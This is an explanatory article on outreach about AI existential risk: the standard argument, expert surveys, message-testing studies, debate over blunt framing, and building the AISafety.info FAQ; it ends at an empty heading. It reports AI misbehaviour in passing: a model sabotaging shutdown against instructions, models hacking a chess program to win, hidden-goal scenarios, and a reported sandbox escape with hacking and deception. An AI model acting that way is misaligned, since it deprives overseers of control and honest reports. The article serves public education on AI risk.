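# Teaching newcomers about AI existential risk: methods, effects and the case for and against outreach

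## What outreach on AI risk tries to do

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Outreach on the subject is any organised effort to inform or persuade people outside the field about it, including question-and-answer sites, videos, courses, open letters, protests and, more recently, advertising campaigns. Most people who do this work think companies are on course to build systems more capable than humans before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend. They disagree a good deal about which people to tell and what to ask them to do.

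### The argument that newcomers meet

Most introductions teach some version of the same four-step argument. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a typical one, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, in 2025. Zershaaneh's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile* describes it as a detailed introduction that replaced a mostly theoretical article from 2022.

The argument starts from the claim that AI may come to exceed human ability at most mental work. 80,000 Hours bases this claim largely on economic incentives. A system that could do the jobs of managers, scientists and engineers would be worth an enormous amount, AI companies have said they want to build one, and AI can complete increasingly long software tasks. This part of the argument has held up well. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), a guide for general readers, mentions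 AI systems that were already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

Next, the goals of such a system may differ from ours. Developers train AI systems on huge quantities of text, then reinforce some outputs and discourage others, and the resulting behaviour is not always what they intended. Sometimes a system follows the letter of an instruction but misses its point, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, some models told to win at chess hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. Training can also produce a goal that fits the training examples but goes wrong elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation. One system learned to win a video game race in which a coin always lay along the route. When the coin was somewhere else, the system went after it and sometimes lost. Newcomers often reply that software has no goals at all. 80,000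 Hours answers that it makes sense to talk about a self-driving car's goal as long as doing so helps people predict what the car will do. On that reading, the argument does not depend on whether an AI system wants anything.

The third step is that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it. Just as anyone driving to another city needs fuel, a system with nearly any long-term aim benefits from money, computing power and continued operation. This is called instrumental convergence. There is some evidence of it in existing systems. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down, sometimes after explicit instructions to allow them. 80,000 Hours describes the evidence as "far from definitive". Experiments on present models also can't remove the objection that power may be useful to an agent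 without the agent seeking it. Plenty of capable people could reach their goals more easily with more power but never try to seize it. 80,000 Hours lists this objection and answers it.

Finally, correction may come too late. Engineers usually improve a product by fixing the faults that made it fail. But a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals would do best to behave well while its developers could still change it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good goals. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which companies run hundreds of millions of copies of one roughly human-level system, and the copies do useful work while hiding a common aim until the economy depends on them.

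The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), split the argument more finely, into six premises about what will happen by 2070. All six must hold for the argument to succeed, so a reader can grant most of them and still think catastrophe unlikely.

Many AI experts reject or doubt a step in the argument. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 43% that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact shares deserve little weight. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers and analysed 1,580 replies, again from about a tenth of those invited. The median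 respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. This and that figure can both be true, since a one-in-ten chance at no fixed date doesn't mean the danger is imminent. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove or disprove the claim.

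### Four audiences

How much of this argument a person needs depends on what that person could do with it.

The general public has no direct say over what AI companies build, but it can influence them through votes, letters to representatives and a shared sense of which worries are reasonable. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

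People who might join the field are a far smaller group, and they need a much deeper understanding, enough to pick a research problem or change jobs. Courses, fellowships and career advice serve them. Joining the field can mean a large pay cut. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit that paid a third as much.

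Working AI researchers and company staff know the technology better than most of the people who try to persuade them, but they may not know the argument for AI risk. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned, and Field takes this as a sign that clearer teaching would help. That may be right, but the correlations are weak, and worry about AI could instead lead people to learn the vocabulary. When Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical essays. Staff at the leading companies have more influence than most groups of their size because they can object to a project, slow it down or resign. Dony Christie, who organised the San Francisco picnic, chose a park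 between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping employees of both would meet there and work out a deal.

Of the audiences for outreach, policymakers can do the most and need the least philosophy. They need to know what a rule could require, what evidence there is for it and who will support them if they propose it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would show policymakers how AI can evade human control, and founded Palisade. A couple of years later, Ladish concluded that the field now had plenty of such research but lacked people who could explain it to everyone else.

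Outreach aimed at one of these groups also reaches others. Congressional staff see videos made for teenagers, and warnings to legislators end up on the news. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money behind the opposing camps has polarised the field, so policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or push back against.

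### From a view to a changed institution

A lot has to happen between someone watching a video about AI risk and a company or government acting differently. The process can be divided into six steps.

| Link | What it means | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The person saw or heard the message | Views, minutes watched, copies sold |
| Understood | The person can restate the argument and say where it might fail | Comprehension questions |
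| Believed | The person thinks the risk is real, or likelier than before | The same questions before and after |
| Thought important | The person ranks the issue high among all others | Rankings against jobs, prices or health |
| Acted on | The person changes jobs, lobbies, donates or votes differently | Records of behaviour some time later |
| Institution changed | A company, funder or government does what it otherwise would not have done | Decisions, plus evidence of what caused them |

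Most measurements stop at the first three links, mainly because the others cost more to measure. Platforms count views for free, and a short questionnaire can record a change of belief on the spot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used one with the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience already put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. This shows one hazard of the method, which is that people who give up an evening to hear about AI risk are not typical newcomers. A questionnaire they fill in at the event also can't show what they do a month later.

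80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the present gap is in salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among all others. It says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the matter is not yet extremely important to them. Someone can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and still vote on the price of groceries. If that diagnosis is right, a campaign that only raises the number of believers is spreading a belief that is already fairly common.

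Institutional change is the hardest step to credit to anyone. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the movement, Campos and Schiff explain why using the example of Alice, a researcher who receives a grant. The grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which may be small if ten other teams were pursuing the same result. Similarly, when a campaign ends in a new law, legislators might have passed it anyway after some accident. Success at preventing a catastrophe is even harder to measure, because there is nothing to count when one doesn't happen.

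The links in this chain do not always come in order, and the final change may be one the campaigners would have wanted to prevent. A few influential readers can change an institution while the public knows nothing about the subject. For example, fear of AI helped lead some people to found their own AI companies. Action can also be harmful. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly written online about existential risk and posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack.

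### From forum essays to advertising

The argument is older than the AI companies it now concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. By 2005, Campos and Schiff write, its staff had realised that a superintelligence might greatly harm people or even cause their extinction, and the institute began to work on that risk instead. Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in long essays on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the essays. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates an early statement of the third step, Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives", to 2008. Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in 2009 about twenty people worried about AI risk lived in the southern Bay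 Area, and many more commented on the blogs.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these ideas to a wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a New York Times bestseller. Many AI researchers dismissed the concern. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

For most of the next decade, advocates spoke mainly to elites. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on grants and nonprofits that urged AI companies, universities, think tanks and governments to take the risk seriously, and that trained people to work there. One reason was that the field saw alignment as a technical problem. Campos and Schiff point out that the public can do little about such a problem, whereas anyone can eat less meat or join a climate march. Advocates also feared that clumsy publicity would discredit the subject, or that publicity about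 superintelligence would start a race to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the fear of a race was reasonable in hindsight, since Bostrom's book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. It also argues that the quiet strategy left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals then filled. Some advocates did address the public. Grace talked about AI risk on Chilean television and radio in 2018 and came away optimistic about this kind of outreach.

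OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave AI risk an audience without any need for outreach. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found such worries hard to voice, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave another reason in an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC, which Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk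 of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

The sentence contained none of the four steps and proposed no measure, which is probably why people who agreed on little else could sign it. It offered newcomers the authority of its signatories. The chief executives' names did much to make it news, Campos and Schiff judge, but they also raised the suspicion that companies were advertising the power of their own products. Grace wrote her recollections to rebut the cruder form of that charge, that the executives had invented the idea of AI risk, and they do rebut it, since she was arguing about AI risk before any of those companies existed. As one of her commenters observed, whether some executives later found the idea convenient is a separate question.

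Public activism grew after 2023 but stayed small, and most of the people involved were experts. Outreach turned to mass audiences in 2025 and 2026. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence from people as different as Prince Harry, Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation put the subject on national television. By October the Center for AI Safety, which had sought out Turing Award winners in 2023, was supporting a campaign by video creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers.

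The message changed along with the audience. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute paid for an $8 million American advertising campaign. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes two of the campaign's 60-second advertisements. In one, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and in the other, he or she praises the hands that built America. As Combs describes them, neither advertisement mentions extinction.

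## Choosing the audience and the message

Anyone explaining AI risk to newcomers has to decide whether to start with extinction. Some organisers say plainly that advanced AI might kill everyone and then give their reasons. Others start with harms people already feel, such as lost jobs or chatbots that befriend children, and hope to build concern about larger dangers, or at least support for laws that would help with both. The dispute is mostly about how to talk to the general public, since future researchers have to learn the extinction argument anyway.

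### The 2025 message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should start from everyday harms, largely because of how 1,063 Americans responded to 18 short messages. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People who run campaigns for a living may be inclined to think the right message is decisive. But the four also write that early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail.

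The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 and included three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length, but some stated a risk, while others appealed to what most people think or told a story. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

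The researchers scored the messages with a polling method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. An average respondent therefore saw each message a little over three times, alongside different messages each time. A message's score rose when people picked it as the strongest and fell when they picked it as the weakest, so a score of zero meant that both happened about equally often. Pollsters like this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

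Messages about jobs scored highest on average, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to inflation and the cost of living. The three messages about children also did very well, all about equally. Voters of both parties care about children's safety, and people in the accompanying focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

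The method only ranks messages against each other, so some theme would have come last even if every message had made people want to act. Each theme also had only three messages. The therapist message alone lowered the mental health average from about zero, and a poorly worded sentence about extinction could have had a similar effect. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

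A British experiment avoids some of these problems. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 people to read about different harms from AI, and describes the results in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Of the 11 arguments tested, environmental damage made people most willing to act and extinction least. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in which a tech founder argues against leading with extinction, gives the scores as 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

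Extinction came last in both studies, but their results on jobs differ. This may be because the American test had no environmental messages, or because people don't always act on what worries them. Social Change Lab has some stake in the environmental result. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its backers, and that fund now supports campaigns against data centres. But Social Change Lab registered the trial in advance, which leaves less room for that stake to shape the results.

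### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing beliefs and play down whatever reminded them. On this view, a message like "everyone dies" catches people's attention but then makes them look for a reason to dismiss it.

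They also blame a poor grasp of exponential growth. In the old story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The total is about four billion grains halfway through the board and more than 18 quintillion by the last square. People tend to underestimate such growth, even if they are educated and know about this bias. A scenario in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and so improve faster and faster, therefore feels unrealistic to most people.

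The third reason is that existential risk is hard to relate to personally. People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Any parent can imagine a lonely child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films like *The Terminator* help people picture one, but the killer robots make the real argument easier to laugh at.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is inferred from other fields. They had no experiment showing that these mechanisms operate when people hear about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. They answer that in 1983 many people remembered the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is consistent with the explanation based on personal reference, but it weakens the one based on fear of death,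 because the film changed opinion even though memories of bombed cities hardly make death easier to think about.

### Fear and hope

An Oxford master's student tested more directly whether frightening people makes them avoid the subject. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read different versions of an article saying that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

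Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five and ten years. They also said whether they would support a federal agency for AI, like the one that approves drugs, and a six-month pause on some AI development. They were then asked whether they planned to read more about the risks or talk about them in the next six months.

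The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The share who called existential risk from AI extremely low fell to a third of its level in the control group, and the share who called it extremely high rose from 2% to 9%. The fearful article also raised support for a pause the most. All three articles raised support for a federal agency, the hopeful one slightly more than the others, though chance could explain the difference. Support for the agency seemed to depend on whether readers believed regulation would work and whether they found the article credible. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people a little more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

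The fearful article did best on risk, though it should have done worst if thoughts of death mainly made people defensive. But readers found it less credible, which limited its effect. The experiment had clear weaknesses, some of which the student pointed out. It had too many outcomes and too few firm predictions, and because it used only one article per tone, something other than tone could explain the differences. It also compared only articles about catastrophe, with none about jobs or children.

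### Which people to address

Trippenbach and colleagues also tried to find the people most likely to act, using a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. The researchers merged overlapping questions into a smaller set of scales to avoid counting the same thing several times. A statistical model then sorted people into 20 groups, five of which stood out as both worried about AI and inclined to take civic action.

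The researchers focus on two groups. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, are keen users of AI, protest more than average and are twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost all of their job. The "World Guardians", about 31.2 million, are older, better off and more worried about society than about themselves, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI. These groups look like sensible places to start, but the message test used a different sample, so it can't show which message would work best on either group.

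### The case for bluntness

In its communications strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) rejected the advice to save up credibility and avoid sounding weird. It said that many other groups already put out a watered-down message, though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. An employee adds in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that MIRI will have failed if people conclude only that superintelligence needs somewhat better rules, because its message is that nobody should build it.

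In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025), MIRI's president, makes the fullest case for speaking openly about superintelligence. He describes people who fear it but talk about something else, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect that to go down better. He says it often doesn't, because listeners notice when someone seems ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful. Talking about the milder worry also uses up time, he argues, confuses people who are trying to work out what the speaker thinks, and can lose allies who agree about superintelligence but disagree about the milder worry.

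Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research learned to be blunt by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they usually want to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die". The campaign group ControlAI provides somewhat stronger evidence for bluntness. Some people advised it to focus on current issues, but it talked to British lawmakers about extinction. In little more than a year it briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 supported its campaign, according to Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026).

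This shows that blunt talk need not scare politicians off, and that many fears about it were exaggerated. It doesn't show that bluntness works better than the alternative, because ControlAI had no comparison group that heard only about jobs, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be interested. The stranger in the bar is curious but hasn't done anything yet. Both sides could be right, since a sentence that starts a conversation well may still be bad at getting a petition signed.

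### Allies for a different cause

Soares's point about confusion matters most when a campaign succeeds. People who join because of water and electricity bills will want something done about those bills. In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. ZNetwork reports that Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water, and the project went ahead. This was a real victory for the people who drink the water, but it did nothing to limit what AI systems the data centre might one day run.

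Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some measures against everyday harms would also help against catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots. The tech founder, who likewise wants to start from everyday harms, cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of a campaign after the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and now covers far more than the harm that prompted it. But the founder says the least proven claim in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is that measures against everyday harms overlap with rules for the most advanced AI.

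The same disagreement arose over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on large AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had wanted its sponsors to say openly that the bill was about extinction and to write it accordingly. A commenter objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and would have had fewer supporters. Soares recalled thinking at the time that the change would make the bill less likely to pass but do more good for the public conversation. The two agreed on much of the likely effect but disagreed about how much a law was worth compared with a clearer debate.

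Speakers can also be blunt without being certain. Another commenter on Soares's essay doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but agrees that people should state their beliefs without embarrassment. A speaker who puts the risk at 10% would be insincere if they repeated MIRI's message.

### After the summer of 2026

Supporters of bluntness can also say that the evidence against it is old. The message test is from October 2025 and the British experiment from March 2026, and AI has since given people more to worry about. The best evidence that this matters comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by the research firm Engagious, which ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script about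 AI risk.

In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the rounds, the full story of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident came out. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

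There was no random assignment, and the second script differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. The size of the effect is therefore unknown. Talking about catastrophe did become easier once there was an example, which fits the theory behind the 2025 test that people dismiss dangers without precedent.

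Engagious recommends that a speaker do both, beginning with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then telling the story of the incident, turning to catastrophe and finally proposing specific rules. The firm also found in its first round that participants supported all six of the rules it tested, including a "kill switch" and government safety tests, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those rules therefore doesn't need the extinction argument, but a campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence does, because the demand makes little sense to anyone who doesn't see the danger. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which of these laws they want.

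### Idea inoculation

People in the field use the term "idea inoculation" for a more specific form of the old fear that clumsy publicity would discredit the subject. Someone who first meets a weak or silly version of an argument may dismiss it and then resist a better version too. The name comes from vaccines, which use a weakened germ to teach the body to fight the real one. Some people in the field concluded that outreach was best left to a few careful speakers, because a bad first impression might be very hard to undo.

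In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied something similar. He showed people weak arguments against beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal, along with replies to those arguments. When the beliefs later came under strong attack, these people held on to them better than people who had read only arguments in their favour. Many later experiments have found the same kind of resistance.

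McGuire's experiments only partly support the fear that weak arguments for AI risk will make newcomers resist stronger ones. His subjects were defending a belief they already held, and they saw the weak attack refuted. Most newcomers have no settled view of AI risk, and a clumsy video about it doesn't come with a rebuttal. The theory applies better to someone who first hears the argument from an opponent who states it badly and then refutes it. If that is the danger, keeping quiet makes it worse, because more people will first hear the argument from opponents.

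The Oxford experiment is a little more reassuring. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, but those who read it were far less likely than the control group to call the risk extremely low. The experiment only covered a first encounter, though. A proper test would compare people who saw a weak case and later a strong one with people who saw only the strong one, and none of the experiments above did this.

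Both camps would drop one weak argument, that people should worry even if the chance of disaster is tiny. A commenter on Soares's essay warned against it because people hear the same pitch from conspiracy theorists and get-rich-quick schemes. Soares agrees that the argument does damage, and adds that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny.

### Plain words

Nobody in this debate argues for using jargon. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells volunteers to use simple language, partly because many of the people they want to reach aren't native English speakers. It also tells them to show emotion and stress uncertainty. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends using real examples and showing how people design and run AI systems, so that listeners see people can also change them. This fits the Oxford finding that readers supported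 regulation more when they thought it would work.

Comparisons with other risks also need care. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that the 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war may have annoyed people who care about those causes or seemed far-fetched to them, although its data couldn't show whether it did.

Ladish told the creators in Berkeley that terms like "recursive self-improvement" and "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to most people. Someone in the field might say, "Recursive self-improvement could produce a mesa-optimizer that stays deceptively aligned until deployment." A newcomer could follow this instead: "AI companies use AI to build better AI. One of these systems could end up with a goal its makers didn't intend, and behave well until they can no longer stop it."

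The new version is about three times as long, which is normal because each technical term stood for a whole sentence. It describes "recursive self-improvement" as something companies do, so the listener knows who is responsible. It replaces "mesa-optimizer" with the term's meaning, a trained system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. The new version omits "deployment" because it only mattered as the point after which correction gets harder. It keeps "could" because the sentence would otherwise be more frightening and claim more than most people who study the subject believe.

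## Writing an FAQ

A list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) is useful because readers can go straight to what they want to know. One of the most ambitious FAQs on AI existential risk is AISafety.info, also known as Stampy after its mascot. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started it, and volunteers and paid editors wrote most of the answers.

AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site to dangers on the scale of human extinction from future AI systems that can outsmart people and act in ways nobody intended. The site doesn't cover smaller harms or deliberate misuse of AI. Its team wants to inform readers rather than argue for a policy, and to represent every major position where researchers disagree. The narrow scope keeps the work manageable but leaves out most of what people ask about AI.

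### Collecting real questions

In September 2026 nearly 1,000 readers sent The New York Times their questions about AI. According to enikos.gr's *Θα μας «σκοτώσει» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek report on the answers, some readers asked whether AI could destroy humanity, but others asked about their jobs, data centres' water use and the safety of their bank accounts. When NPR (2026) took listeners' questions a month later, one woman asked what to do when her employer pushed her to use AI and her 16-year-old daughter completely opposed it.

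People who do ask about extinction often want to know how it would happen. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reprinted newspaper Q&A, one reader asked "how would artificial intelligence actually kill me?" and complained that the idea sounded too vague to take seriously. Another asked how an AI could keep its power supply running after everyone had died, a good question that a writer who had known the subject for years might never have thought of. A columnist for the Cyprus Mail (2026) objected that experts gave a 10% chance of disaster without clearly explaining the steps, and asked ChatGPT instead.

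*Student project for engaging with AI alignment* describes how volunteers wrote and organised AISafety.info's early questions on a wiki. The team also ran forum threads such as *All AGI safety questions welcome*, where people could ask questions that might seem stupid. Readers who searched the site and found nothing could request an answer, and *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023) said that a writer would start on it. These requests are probably the best source, because they come from people who looked for an answer and couldn't find one. Forum threads are less reliable, since people on those forums have usually heard the argument for AI risk already.

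The editors also recorded different phrasings of a question beside its answer. "Can't we just stop a misbehaving AI?" and "Why not just make an off switch for the AI?" express the same doubt, so one answer can address both.

### Grouping and ordering

*aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, compiled by an outside reader, sorts the site's questions into groups. It starts with an introduction, followed by groups headed "Not convinced?", "Why not just?" and "Isn't the real concern…", then research and ways to help. These groups work well because they follow what the reader already accepts. Someone who asks why we can't switch AI off has accepted, at least for the moment, that it might misbehave, but an answer to that question will seem irrelevant to someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

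An author who expects people to read from the top can put the questions in a fixed order, so that each answer builds on the ones before it. Vox's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) has nine questions, beginning with "What is AI?" AISafety.info can't assume that readers have seen earlier answers, because they may arrive at any answer from a search engine. According to Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, the site's home page in March 2026 opened with the claims that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Below them, a reader could click on "Wait, AI will do what?" or on one of four claims: AI is advancing fast, it may pursue goals, it can win a conflict against us, and experts are highly concerned.

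So the site leads with extinction, the theme that did worst in the American and British message tests. This matters less here because those tests measured whether members of the public would act, and most visitors to an AI safety site are already curious.

According to the announcement of the *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, FAQs are usually either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. AISafety.info addressed this by showing a few questions and opening related ones when the reader clicked. The answer about switching AI off, for example, leads to questions about why an AI would resist and whether engineers could build one that shuts down after a set time. A good link takes up the doubt that the previous answer is most likely to raise. But early readers complained that the open questions piled up until they couldn't tell which had led to which.

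Readers of an interactive FAQ choose which answers to read, so some will read only half of the argument. In its funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the AISafety.info team worried about convincing people that AI is powerful without also convincing them that alignment is hard. Someone who reads only the answers about what AI could do might decide to build it.

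### Writing and checking the answers

The first Distillation Fellowship, in 2023, offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work condensing long papers and essays into short answers that link to the originals. Applicants first had to write or improve answers as volunteers on Discord, a chat platform. They asked other volunteers for feedback, revised their answers and then asked a reviewer to check them before they went on the site.

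The organisers also judged applicants by how well they helped other writers, partly through a voting system described in *EigenKarma*. An ordinary forum adds up everyone's votes, but this system gives each vote a weight that depends on how much the person viewing the score trusts the voter. If Ana votes for Ben's comments, Ben's votes start to count a little in the scores Ana sees. The votes of people Ben trusts also start to count, but less. This protects a small project from spam and fake votes. A mathematician who commented on the proposal feared it would also encourage gatekeeping and groupthink, since nobody yet trusts a newcomer. This matters for an FAQ because the volunteers who find its answers unconvincing may be the most useful ones and may also be the least likely to collect votes.

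The team chose its second group of fellows largely through a three-day writing event in June 2023, which it described in *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon*. AISafety.info gave each answer one main author, who had the final say during the event, and asked participants to rank the people who had helped them most. Writers could use a language model for a first draft if they labelled it as such and took responsibility for any errors, but the organisers advised against this for anyone who didn't know the subject well enough to spot invented facts.

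*Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported in October 2023 that 280 answers were live and hundreds more were in draft. It asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for help, especially in finding factual or logical errors that weren't obvious, and asked experts to advise on their own specialities. One of the most useful comments came from a reader who was not an AI expert and read the introduction as if they knew nothing about the subject. The introduction began by saying that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, and the reader asked what they were capable of. Experts would probably have missed this because they know what "capable" means in the field. They could also miss one-sidedness if they all accept the conclusion, so at least one checker should be someone who doesn't.

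Vox's explainer and the online pages of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, are more consistent than a site with dozens of writers. The book's pages can also send readers to a chapter for the longer argument, as *Can we just pull the plug?* does. These pages mainly serve people who want to know how Yudkowsky and Soares would reply. AISafety.info has a harder job because it tries to represent a whole field, and people in that field disagree.

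### Paying for it

When AISafety.info applied for more money in 2023, it had already received two grants for writing, about $46,000 from a charity called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they come to about $360 for each answer live at the soft launch, although volunteers had written some of those answers earlier and the fellows also worked on drafts. Another funder, Lightspeed Grants, offered $75,000 for a further fellowship but had not accepted a larger request for software developers.

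An FAQ still needs money after it is written, because someone has to keep hundreds of answers correct. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from AISafety.info, begins "Stampy is about to die". The project was spending $6,000 a month instead of its usual $12,000, and had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal, which would have lasted three or four months. The site was online in March 2026, with a chatbot for questions the written answers didn't cover, and the team was running a reader survey to help set its priorities.

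### "Why not just switch it off?"

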